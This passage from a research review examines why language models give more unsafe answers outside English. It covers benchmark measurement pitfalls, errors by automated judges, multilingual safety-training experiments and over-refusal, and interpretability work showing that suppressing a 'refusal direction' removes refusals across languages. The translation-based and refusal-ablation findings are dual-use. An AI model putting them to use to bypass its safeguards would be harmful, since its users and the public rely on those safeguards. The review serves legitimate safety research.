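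Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations were even more weakly related to τ than the automatic measures were. A weak average relationship can still hide a few serious errors, though. The largest τ values belong to a request about hot-wiring a car, which had become a question about warming one up in Bengali. The answers to it counted as unsafe 57% of the time, though some may have been harmless advice about engines. The raters found 40 of 945 translations poor or unintelligible, while the benchmark's makers had aimed for a pass rate above 97%.

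Whether a model responds safely seems to depend more on the prompt than on the language it is in. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of predicting whether a response would be safe, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language's average rate alone scored 0.53, partly because the differences between languages run in opposite directions in different model families. The model's average scored 0.70, and the full formula scored 0.94. When they held out all the data for one language, the formula still scored 0.875, so most of what predicts a refusal carries over from one language to another. A developer could therefore estimate many failures in an untested language from the languages already tested, but would miss those on prompts with a large τ.

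### Tests that start from safe English answers

Another way to measure the gap is to keep only the prompts that a model answered safely in English and count how many it answers unsafely in another language. An October 2026 study of 79 languages reported mean unsafe rates of 21.9% to 44.4% on such prompts. These rates can be well above zero even when the model is no less safe in any other language than in English, so they don't measure how much safety is lost in translation.

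Suppose a model fails on 10% of 1,000 harmful prompts in English and on 10% of the same prompts in Tajik, with the failures falling independently. It answers 900 prompts safely in English. In Tajik it fails on 90 of those 900, a rate of 10%, while the English rate is zero because only prompts with safe English answers were included. Starting from the 900 prompts that were safe in Tajik would instead give a 10% failure rate in English. If the model's answers vary between runs, even a second run in English would produce some failures among the prompts that passed the first time.

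The measure is still useful if a study also reports the ordinary English rate. Let *u_E* and *u_L* be the unsafe-answer rates in English and in the other language over all prompts. Let *c* be the rate in the other language among prompts that were safe in English, and *d* the rate among prompts that were unsafe in English. Then

$$u_L = (1-u_E)\,c + u_E\,d$$

A prompt that gets an unsafe answer in English is usually more likely than other prompts to get one in another language, so *d* is normally at least as large as *c*. That makes *u_L* at least *c*, and the true gap at least *c* − *u_E*. With *c* at 21.9% and an English rate of 2%, the gap would be at least 19.9 percentage points, but with an English rate of 20%, it could be as small as 1.9. Comparing unconditional rates measures the gap directly. Welo Data (2025), which also tested 79 languages, reported that unsafe answers about hate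 and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to 40–50% in several low-resource languages. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it has an interest in finding a large gap.

Counting a prompt as a failure if it draws an unsafe answer in any language also causes confusion. Counted this way, GPT-4 failed on 27.3% of MultiJail prompts, although its average unsafe rate outside English was 6.0%. The count grows as testers add languages, so it doesn't measure how safe the model is in any one language. It does show that failures overlap, since independent failures across the nine languages would have brought the count to about 43%.

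### Errors by automated judges

Nobody can read 1.9 million answers, so most of these studies rely on a language model to judge them. Such judges make mistakes, and a gap can appear just because they make more mistakes in one language. Suppose a judge misses a share *m* of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones. If the true unsafe-answer rate is *u*, the study will report

$$u_{\text{reported}} = u(1-m) + (1-u)f$$

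Suppose 3% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Javanese, and the judge misses 10% of the unsafe answers in each language. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in English and 8% in Javanese, the reported unsafe rates are 4.6% and 10.5%. The model would appear to give unsafe answers more than twice as often in Javanese, even though the true rates are equal. False flags have such a large effect because nearly all the answers are safe.

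ChatGPT, which judged the answers in XSafety, agreed with human annotators on 88.5% of 1,400 cases. That is accurate enough to support a gap between 1% and 37%, but it gives much weaker support for ranking Spanish (8.5%) against Arabic (9.2%). GPT-4, though more capable, was not necessarily a better judge. In 100 cases where the two models disagreed, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had wrongly called 70 safe answers unsafe.

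Judges have improved since 2023. In the Stanford study, two authors checked 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 about whether the answer was safe on 93% and 97% of them. But they checked only 30 responses per language, many of them with Google Translate. The choice of judge still affected the results. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2, the unsafe-answer rate of GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7% on the same responses. Judges also disagreed with one another more often in Javanese (16% of responses) than in English (9.5%).

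In a joint test by several governments, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, more than 6,000 prompts were put into ten languages. The automated judges disagreed substantially with human experts in several of them, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises testers to validate a judge separately in every language before relying on it. If a developer used a judge's scores as feedback, the judge's errors would also carry over into training.

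### Refusals that are really confusion

The Stanford check found little incomprehension, but it covered commercial models in languages with tens of millions of speakers. Results can be quite different for a weaker model. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested an open model in Hausa before any safety training in that language. The model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts, the highest refusal rate in this section. However, a judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It mostly couldn't write usable Hausa, so its refusal rate alone would make it look safer than the other models.

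Human labels can separate real refusals from failures to engage with the prompt. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), annotators rated the answers of six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin for harmfulness, helpfulness and comprehension. Most of the models refused less and gave more unsafe answers outside English, but much of the apparent safety in Yoruba came from a failure to engage with the prompt. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) labels the answers of models that search the web in more detail, separating real refusals, misunderstandings, garbled text and general answers with nothing usable in them.

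The type of prompt can also reverse the result. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that direct requests mostly drew more harmful answers outside English, whereas elaborate jailbreak prompts drew less harmful ones. On the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 27.8 percentage points more often in Bengali than in English, and the answers it did give were less harmful. This suggests that the model complied less because it had trouble following long role-play instructions in other languages, rather than because it was safer in them.

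Part of that drop may come from the length limit. The test stopped every answer at 768 tokens, and many scripts need more tokens than English for the same content, so an answer in Bengali is more likely to break off before it reaches any harmful detail. The same bias would make the measured increases on direct requests too small.

### Small samples and repeated answers

Many tests use only a few dozen prompts and run each one once. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five (Tagalog) and eight (Swahili and Bengali) in each of the others. Together, the other five languages had 35 unsafe answers in 375, against none in 75 for English, so some gap between English and the rest is likely. The sample is too small to compare the other languages with each other.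 The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 15% for Tagalog and about 5% to 20% for Swahili, so the two overlap widely. The English rate could also be as high as 5%.

Chance also affects measured refusal rates because a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. Zhang and colleagues found more of these borderline prompts in low-resource languages than in English, so a single response per prompt is less reliable in those languages. They chose to collect ten responses per prompt after running a simulation in which every configuration's safety depended on one underlying factor. The largest pattern in the simulated data captured 24% of the variation with one response per prompt and 73% with ten.

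These problems also affect model rankings. When the researchers ranked their 61 configurations by estimated ability (θ) instead of by raw unsafe-answer rate, 43% of them moved by at least ten places. Neither ranking is right for every purpose, since a person choosing a chatbot cares about the actual rate in their own language. Within a single language, the rankings by raw rate and by ability in that language agreed closely. Most of the disagreement came from averaging over languages, so a company that publishes only one multilingual safety score leaves out the Swahili result that a Swahili speaker needs.

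The prompts also limit precision. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details. The benchmark counts a refusal to answer it as safe, even though that would be an over-refusal.

### Consumer chatbots in Persian

Most of these tests query models through an API. A consumer product may add filters, web search and hidden instructions, any of which could work differently in different languages. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether safety failures in languages other than English come from the models, the classifiers around them or both, and recommends testing the model and the product separately.

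In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 in English and Persian. It published the results in July as *Lost in Translation*. ADL asked each chatbot eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, ten times in each language. (ADL gives the total as 800 responses, but this design produces 640.) All four were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. When a question described American behaviour as "Jewlike", Gemini's English answers called the word antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed strategy and national interests. Asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok firmly rejected the idea in English but hedged in Persian.

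ADL reports no refusal rates, and few of its questions call for a refusal. The researchers compared the answers by reading them, using machine translation for the Persian ones, and a native speaker reviewed a sample of only 20. They also knew which language each answer came from, so their expectations could have affected the comparison. Still, the examples they publish are striking, and they come from newer and more capable models than most of those in the Stanford study.

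ADL separates failures to recognise a slur from gaps in knowledge. The Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common insult, so it often appears in Persian training text without any comment on its origins. Feedback from Persian speakers might help models recognise the slur, although ADL warns that some annotators could miss it too. More examples of refusals in Persian would not fix the gaps in knowledge. ChatGPT supplied nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones, and Gemini's Persian answers treated a war already under way as hypothetical.

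## Experiments that change the languages of safety training

Researchers can train copies of a model on different sets of languages, using the same method, to find out whether it learned to refuse in Polish from Polish examples or from English ones. Few such experiments measure refusals, and their results depend heavily on the model. English-only training usually removes most unsafe answers in well-resourced languages, but it sometimes leaves far more of them than multilingual training does. In languages with very little text, even training in the language itself can have little effect.

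### Twelve European languages

The most direct test uses RefusEU, a dataset of refusal pairs that Krasnodębska and colleagues built in 12 European languages. They took two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters) whose refusals had been disabled and trained them with DPO on four different sets of languages. Each language had 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test prompts, spread over the same 14 categories of harm. Two safety classifiers judged the answers, and GPT-4o-mini broke ties.

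The figures in the table are rates of unsafe answers. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more digital text than Hausa or Tajik.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, lower-resource | 8B, all 12 | 70B, lower-resource | 70B, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 59.0% | 59.4% | 68.7% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 2.5% | 9.1% | 5.1% |
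| Six higher-resource | 17,334 | 3.8% | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 6.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Training the 70B model on English pairs alone removed more than 90% of its unsafe answers. But it still gave about eleven times as many unsafe answers as it did after balanced training, mostly in a few languages. With English pairs alone, 19.8% of its answers in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak were unsafe, compared with 2.1% in Polish. The rate in English was close to zero, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem.

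The 8B model showed the opposite, with English-only training doing slightly better than balanced training, which was the worst of the four sets. English-only training also did better on RTP-LX, a separate toxicity benchmark that Krasnodębska and colleagues ran only on the 8B models, at 1.0% against 2.2%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough to ensure safety in other languages. They also write that the balanced set gave the lowest rates at both sizes, but their own results contradict this at 8B. Their main conclusion still seems right as advice to a developer, since a method that leaves one Slovenian request in five with an unsafe answer at one model size is unreliable. But it is too strong as a general claim about transfer, because half of the experiment contradicts it.

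The results also look noisy. The 70B model trained on all the study's languages except English had an unsafe-answer rate of 8.3% in Polish, higher than the English-only model's rate, even though only the first model was trained on Polish pairs. Each set of languages has one reported run, so it is hard to know how much the rates would change if someone repeated the training.

### More languages or more data?

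The balanced set has twelve times as many pairs as the English set, and every run used its data three times. The balanced model therefore got far more training, as well as training in more languages.

Judging by the published settings, this could matter a lot at 70B. If each processor handled its own examples, as is usual, the English-only run made about 180 updates to the 70B model and the balanced run about 2,170. The 8B model, trained on half as many processors, would have received about 360 updates from the same English pairs. So English-only training may look worse at 70B partly because the larger model got fewer updates. In the toy model above, further English training raised refusals in other languages even after refusals in English could barely rise any further.

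The set of six higher-resource languages gives some idea of the effect of volume. It has six times as many pairs as the English set but none in the lower-resource languages, and it reduced the 70B model's rate in those languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. The balanced set has only twice as many pairs as the six-language set, but it includes the lower-resource languages, and it reduced the rate to 0.8%. Covering a language therefore probably helps beyond the effect of added volume. A run with 34,668 English pairs, or with 2,889 pairs divided among the 12 languages, would have tested this properly.

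Krasnodębska and colleagues trained separate copies of the smaller model (8B) on one language each, using the same number of pairs (2,889) for every language. The table compares training in English with training in the language of the test.

| Test language | Unsafe-answer rate after English training | After training in the test language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Italian | 2.9% | 4.7% |
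| French | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Spanish | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Portuguese | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Polish | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Czech | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Slovak | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Slovenian | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Lithuanian | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Latvian | 6.2% | 8.1% |

In seven of eleven cases, English pairs did better than the same number of pairs in the test language. This is the strongest evidence for transfer in the experiment. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. After training on Latvian alone, the model's average rate over the 12 languages was about 21%, and its rate in English was 35%.

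Related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese, help each other, as Krasnodębska and colleagues point out, but English helped each of these four more than its related language did.

Differences in the quality of the pairs may explain part of this. A researcher checked 100 pairs per language in machine translation and found that every preferred answer was a safe refusal. The rejected answer was dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 57 of the German ones and 63 of the French and Latvian ones. A model learns less about safety from a pair whose rejected answer is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because French was the best training language after English.

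### Models that had refused before

Meta had trained both Llama models to refuse before those refusals were disabled. DPO on English pairs may therefore have partly restored old behaviour, including refusals in other languages. A model that had never learned to refuse might show less transfer. The original training was probably mostly in English, since other languages made up only 3% of the supervised fine-tuning data for Llama 3 (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025, *Safe at the Margins*).

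Restoration alone would not explain the 8B results, because the English-only version had a lower unsafe-answer rate than Meta's original model. The rate in the lower-resource group was 18.5% for the original and 3.3% after English-only training, and in Slovenian it was 33.7% and 2.1%. But the 70B model's rate in the lower-resource group was 9.1% after English-only training, about twice the 4.4% of Meta's original.

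The test also covers only the categories of harm that appear in training. It leaves out harms specific to one country, which Aakanksha and colleagues included in their training experiments.

### Replies in the wrong language

The low rates at 8B came with a drawback for users. After English-only training, the model replied in the prompt's language to only 23% of Slovak prompts, 41% of Czech prompts and 45% of German prompts. The other replies were probably mostly in English. A refusal in English counts as safe because it doesn't contain the dangerous information, but it may be useless to a Slovak speaker who wanted help or an explanation.

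The version with balanced training also often replied in the wrong language. Across the 12 languages, both versions replied in the language of the prompt a little under 70% of the time, and the balanced version did so for only 22% of French prompts. It did better than the other version in the lower-resource group, at 70% against 47%. The 70B models almost always replied in the language of the prompt, so replying in another language does not explain their higher rates in Slovenian and Slovak.

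Training changed the models' accuracy on a multilingual multiple-choice test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point. But when Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the 8B models 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, an AI judge found a clear decline. In the lower-resource group, the average correctness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.1 for the starting model, 1.7 after balanced training and 1.1 after English-only training. Some of the published correctness scores are identical to the fluency scores, which looks like a copying error, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

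A model that answers a Slovak request in English would probably score close to the minimum, as would one that refuses the request.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Because every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal and none of the prompts is harmless, a model can lower its loss just by refusing more often, whatever the request. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so some of the improvement in every row of their results could come from models refusing indiscriminately.

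A study of Singlish shows how large this effect can be. Singlish is an English creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Malay, Tamil and several varieties of Chinese. Lim and colleagues trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, on posts from Singaporean web forums. They placed the posts inside prompts, such as a request to continue a conversation. Half of the 25,000 examples were toxic and half were harmless. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the toxic ones.

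They compared supervised fine-tuning and DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs, so it can also learn from harmless prompts that have only one answer. The toxicity rate below is the share of toxic prompts whose responses a Singlish classifier labelled toxic.

| Training | Toxicity rate | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
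|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO, toxic prompts only | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

DPO on toxic prompts alone produced a model that refused more than two-thirds of harmless prompts. The main cause is the lack of harmless examples in the training data, since KTO after supervised fine-tuning also produced a model that refused 30.6% of harmless prompts when Lim and colleagues left those examples out. RefusEU also used DPO on harmful prompts alone, so its models may well refuse too many harmless prompts. The loss of usefulness could also vary by language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) finds that safety training reduces models' usefulness more in most of the five other languages it tested than in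 English.

The toxicity rate in the Singlish study fell by about 83%, not the 99% given in its abstract. The larger figure probably comes from the refusal rate. If the model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts and 8.7% of its responses were toxic, nearly all of the toxic responses must have been refusals. The classifier may have flagged refusals as toxic because they repeated an insult.

Lim and colleagues trained only on Singlish, so their study can't show whether English examples would have worked as well. It does offer some evidence that training in Singlish carries over to standard English. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, the toxicity rate fell from 19.5% to 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning and KTO.

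### Adding other languages to English

Miao and colleagues ran a comparison closer to RefusEU's on models whose refusals were intact. They fine-tuned less than 1% of each model's parameters, chosen for their role in refusals. They trained one version of each model on English safety examples alone and another on the same examples plus translations. On MultiJail, the average attack success rate against Gemma 2 9B fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with English-only training and to 2.3% with multilingual training, so the English examples provided most of the benefit.

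The choice of languages mattered far more with Qwen3 8B. The rate was still 23.4% after English-only training, compared with 8.3% with the translations. Miao and colleagues conclude that what a model learns from English data doesn't reliably carry over to other languages without examples in them. This conclusion fits the Qwen results better than the Gemma results. As in RefusEU, the multilingual set was also larger, so its advantage may not be due to the languages alone. Over-refusal doesn't seem to fully explain the advantage either. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the multilingual version of Qwen refused 5.6%, up from 1.6% before training, and Gemma refused 0.4%.

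Miao and colleagues also trained Gemma on every language in their set except one, then tested it on that language. They did this separately for Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali.

| Language left out | MultiJail rate before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
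| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Results improved in all five languages, though none had training examples. The same paper gives the untrained model's rate in Bengali as 13.0% in one place and 20.3% in another, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. *How I Aligned Your Model* likewise reports that languages absent from training gained nearly as much as those included. English-only training to reduce toxic text has also worked in 17 other languages. A developer therefore may not need examples in every language, though it may need them in more than one.

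### An earlier test with one, five and 23 languages

Work before these refusal experiments had already supported the idea that a few languages can help many others. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, trained Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages but no preference training. They used about 50,000 prompts in total, whether all in English, split among five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) or split among all 23. Keeping the total fixed avoids the main weakness of RefusEU, where adding languages always added data.

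The experiments used both DPO and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that scores answers the model generates during training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table covers only languages not used in preference training.

| Method | Training languages | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | English | 46.3% | 39.3% | 14.4% |
| RLOO | Five | 54.9% | 35.5% | 9.6% |
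| DPO | English | 42.9% | 40.9% | 16.2% |
| DPO | Five | 43.3% | 39.5% | 17.2% |

The English-only RLOO model won 46.3% of comparisons in languages it was not trained on. Because the judge could declare ties, this was still more than it lost, by 7 percentage points, so English feedback did improve the other languages. Training on five languages raised the margin to 19.4 points. The two results cover slightly different sets of languages, because 22 are unseen after English-only training and 18 after training on five.

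The benefit depended on the algorithm. With DPO, going from one language to five raised the margin only from 2.0 to 3.8 points. Covering all 23 languages helped DPO more, raising its margin across the full set of languages from 4.7 points with five to 9.9. RLOO did about as well with five languages as with 23. RefusEU used only DPO, so it may understate how far refusals would carry over with reinforcement learning, though nobody has shown that the pattern holds for refusals.

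These results are about general quality, since the test prompts were ordinary requests and summarization tasks. A model can write better Turkish without refusing harmful requests in Turkish more often. The way Dang and colleagues built their pairs also favours multilingual training. Outside English, one answer in each pair was a machine translation from English and the other came directly from a multilingual model. The reward model ranked the translation lower 91% of the time. Training on several languages could therefore teach a model to avoid prose that sounds translated, which training on English pairs can't do and which has little to do with safety.

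### Direct training in languages with very little text

RefusEU and the Aya experiment cover languages their models could already write reasonably well. The LLaMA-2 experiment by Shen and colleagues included lower-resource languages. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). Their harmful rate is the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

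| Training | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF in all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The base model was about equally unsafe in both groups, so safety training produced almost all of the gap between them. Supervised fine-tuning cut the harmful rate by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the low-resource ones, although both groups had the same amount of data. Training on one low-resource language at a time helped neither group, and using one high-resource language helped only the high-resource group, which is much less transfer than RefusEU found.

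RLHF did even worse because its reward model did not work in the low-resource languages. The model picked the better of two answers 49.4% of the time in those languages, about the same as chance, compared with 63.3% in the high-resource languages. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a reward model, so its small gains must have another cause.

Shen and colleagues proposed that the higher harmful rate in low-resource languages comes from a shortage of text in those languages during pretraining. To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with further pretraining on multilingual data. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in the high-resource ones, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. This result gives their explanation little support but doesn't refute it, since the extra pretraining may have been far too small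 to narrow the gap.

The weak results may have other causes. A fairly small translation model produced the training data, and its Kamba translations may have been poor. Even after fine-tuning, only 28% of the answers in low-resource languages were relevant to the prompt, so the harmful rate is based on a minority of the responses. Meta's chat version also did better in the low-resource languages than the model trained directly on them. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered, but the result suggests that the quality of the training mattered at least as much as whether it included Hausa or Igbo.

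### Missing feedback, weak representation or poor understanding

The 70B results from RefusEU favour missing feedback as the explanation for unsafe answers. The model wrote Slovenian and Slovak well enough to answer in them, and its unsafe-answer rate fell to about 1% once training included pairs in those languages. Some doubt remains because RefusEU does not test for over-refusal, the sign of a weak representation. The Qwen result from Miao and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because refusals on XSTest stayed fairly low.

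At 8B parameters, feedback in the test language was usually no better than English feedback, so there is little sign that English feedback alone left a gap. This fits the argument from shared concepts, at least for European languages, but the model often replied in the wrong language, which makes it a poor example of successful transfer.

The Singlish study is also consistent with the missing-feedback explanation. The model learned to refuse nearly all toxic prompts and only 1% of harmless ones, which would be difficult if it could not tell them apart. Singlish was a favourable case because it shares much of its vocabulary with English. The Aya experiment doesn't help decide between the three explanations, because it measured neither harmful answers nor refusals.

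Shen and colleagues' results point towards both weak representation and poor understanding, but their design can't separate the two. The reward model was trained on thousands of labelled pairs in these languages and still couldn't tell good answers from bad, which suggests weak representation. The large share of irrelevant answers suggests that the model giving them often didn't understand the request.

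*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on safety prompts in several languages and tested them on MultiJail. Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese all appear to have been absent from training. After supervised fine-tuning, one model's attack success rate was 6% or less in the first four, 36% in Javanese and 96% in Swahili. DPO left the Swahili rate at 95%. Missing feedback can't explain why Italian benefited and Swahili didn't, since neither language had feedback of its own. The model probably connected Swahili too weakly to the languages it was trained on. A second model's rate was 6% in Javanese but 51% in Swahili, so the weakness varies between models.

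Poor understanding is clearest in Hausa. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused every harmful prompt after training, but its confused replies had already counted as refusals before training. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 corrected translations raised refusals of harmless prompts from 9.6% to 40.5%. Adding 7,000 uncorrected translations lowered that rate to 24.5% and made the refusals more fluent. DPO then reduced it to 11%, but the model's Hausa became almost as bad as before training. No version scored above 26% for helpfulness on harmless prompts, so none would have been much use to a Hausa speaker.

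## How refusal carries over between languages inside a model

Experiments that vary the training languages measure how far refusals transfer but give only indirect evidence of why. Researchers get more direct evidence by examining what a model computes while it reads a prompt. In well-resourced languages, refusal seems to work much as it does in English. In languages such as Bashkir and Twi, the connection to the English mechanism is far weaker, and researchers disagree about how well models still recognise harm in these languages.

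### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's activations. The list for the prompt's last token is especially informative because the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer.

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a set of harmful prompts *H* and a set of harmless prompts *N* through the model and record the activations *a(x)* for each prompt *x* at one layer and one position. They then subtract one average from the other:

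$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} a(x)$$

Suppose a model represents each prompt with two numbers. In English, they average (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so the refusal direction, which is the difference between these averages, is (4, 0). In another language, the averages are (2, 6) and (1, 6), so the direction is (1, 0). The second number reflects the language and cancels out in the subtraction. The two directions are parallel, but the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is only a quarter as wide in the other language. If the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 3, it will refuse the average harmful prompt in English but answer it in the other language.

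Researchers also test the direction by suppressing or strengthening it and checking whether refusals change. If refusals change, the direction helps cause them and does not merely accompany them. Arditi and colleagues showed this for English in 2024.

### Nearly parallel directions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended the test to 14 languages. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 other languages to make a dataset called PolyRefuse, with 572 harmful test prompts per language. When they suppressed the direction computed from English prompts, refusals fell sharply in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Strengthening the English direction had the opposite effect, and brought Gemma 2 9B's compliance rate to zero in most languages. These results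 suggest that many languages share one refusal mechanism.

The directions themselves were nearly parallel across languages, but the groups of harmful and harmless prompts were usually less distinct outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. For a prompt whose average distance is *d₁* to the others in its own group and *d₂* to those in the other group, the score is

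$$s = \frac{d_2 - d_1}{\max(d_1, d_2)}$$

A score of 0.5 means the other group is twice as far from the prompt as the prompt's own group, and a score near zero means the groups overlap. The table gives the average score beside the compliance rate, which here is the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Score | Qwen2.5 7B: compliance | Score | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Score |
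|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts is a key reason why models answer harmful requests outside English. Some of their evidence supports this. The harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones, and the models refused nearly all of them once the researchers shifted the prompts' activations towards those of the refused prompts. But the silhouette scores fit the explanation badly. In Llama, Yoruba has a better score than German but more than 20 times the compliance rate. Wang and colleagues attribute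 this to harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation that matters for refusal.

Before computing a direction, the researchers dropped every harmful prompt that the model was unlikely to answer with a typical refusal word. This ensures that the direction relates to refusal, but it leaves out the prompts on which the model failed. The finding of parallel directions therefore shows only that when a model does refuse in Thai, it does so in much the same way as in English.

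Gemma kept its two groups about equally distinct in the first four languages and had the lowest compliance rates. *When Safety Speaks a Language* found that in Llama and Qwen, the internal features that predict harmful or safe answers overlap with those that identify the language, especially in the late layers, where the safety signal is strongest. In Gemma, the two kinds of features are largely separate. Interfering with safety features could also change the language of the answer, which may be related to the wrong-language replies that Krasnodębska and colleagues saw after safety training.

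### Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova therefore added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir to PolyRefuse and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. The fourth column gives compliance after she strengthened the English refusal direction.

| Language | Resource class | Compliance | With English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
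| English | 5 | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

A prompt with a score of 0.356 is about 55% farther from the other group than from its own. At 0.046, it is only about 5% farther. Here Yoruba fits the expected order, although its score in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was above German's. A language's score can evidently differ a lot between two models from the same family, or between the layers where researchers measure it.

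The compliance rates for Tajik and Bashkir probably include many confused or useless answers. Even in Belarusian, which the model handles better, an automated judge classified only about 16% of answers as successful attacks, while the compliance rate was nearly 25%.

Adding the English direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so prompts in these languages can still trigger refusals if the signal is strong enough. But the test used harmful prompts, and strengthening the direction pushes harmless prompts towards refusal too. In the two-number example, adding 2 to the first number raises the average harmful prompt in the other language to 4, above the threshold, and the average harmless prompt to 3, right at the threshold. Where harmful and harmless prompts overlap as much as they do in Bashkir, adding the same amount to every prompt would probably make the model refuse many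 harmless requests.

Ivanova also tested directions computed from the low-resource languages. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, and suppressing it raised compliance in English to 93%. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English. It was nearly perpendicular to the English direction at the layer where she measured both, but the Bashkir signal aligned better with English five to ten layers later.

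She concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language, once the comparison allows for compliance rates that were already close to 100%. To make that allowance, she divides the change in compliance by the largest increase still possible:

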